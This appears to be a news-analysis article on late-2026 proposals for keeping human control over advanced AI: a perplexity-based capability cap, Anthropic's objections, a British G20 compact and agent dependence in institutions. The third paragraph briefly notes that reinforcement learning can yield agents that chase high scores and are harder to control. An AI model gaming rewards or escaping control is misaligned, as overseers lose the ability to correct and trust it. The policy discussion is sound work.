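On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web.

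Their suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and lower scores are better. In a post of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

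Kaplan's last point is a particular problem for a proposal about control, because a cap on perplexity could give companies a reason to build agents that are harder to control. Reinforcement learning can make an agent much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, and it may also encourage the pursuit of high scores that worries Christiano. Using several measures, including tests of what agents can do unaided, would answer part of this objection. Someone would still have to judge whether the companies' safeguards were adequate, and METR's October review shows how hard that is even for one company's models.

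British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". His office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure may be the most useful of these, since the public knows about several of this year's incidents only because a company or a government institute chose to publish them. The White House accord leaves such checks mostly to the companies.

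The United States belongs to the G20, and its government rejects global control of superintelligence, so any G20 agreement is likely to be voluntary or vague. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. That order could delay rules that Parliament could pass alone. At the other extreme, the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would not depend on other countries acting first.

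None of these proposals limits how dependent an institution may become on agents, which is the main concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A ministry could address this itself by switching its agents off for a day every few months and having people do the work. An office with 400 flags a day needs nine officials to review them properly, and the exercise would show whether it still has them.
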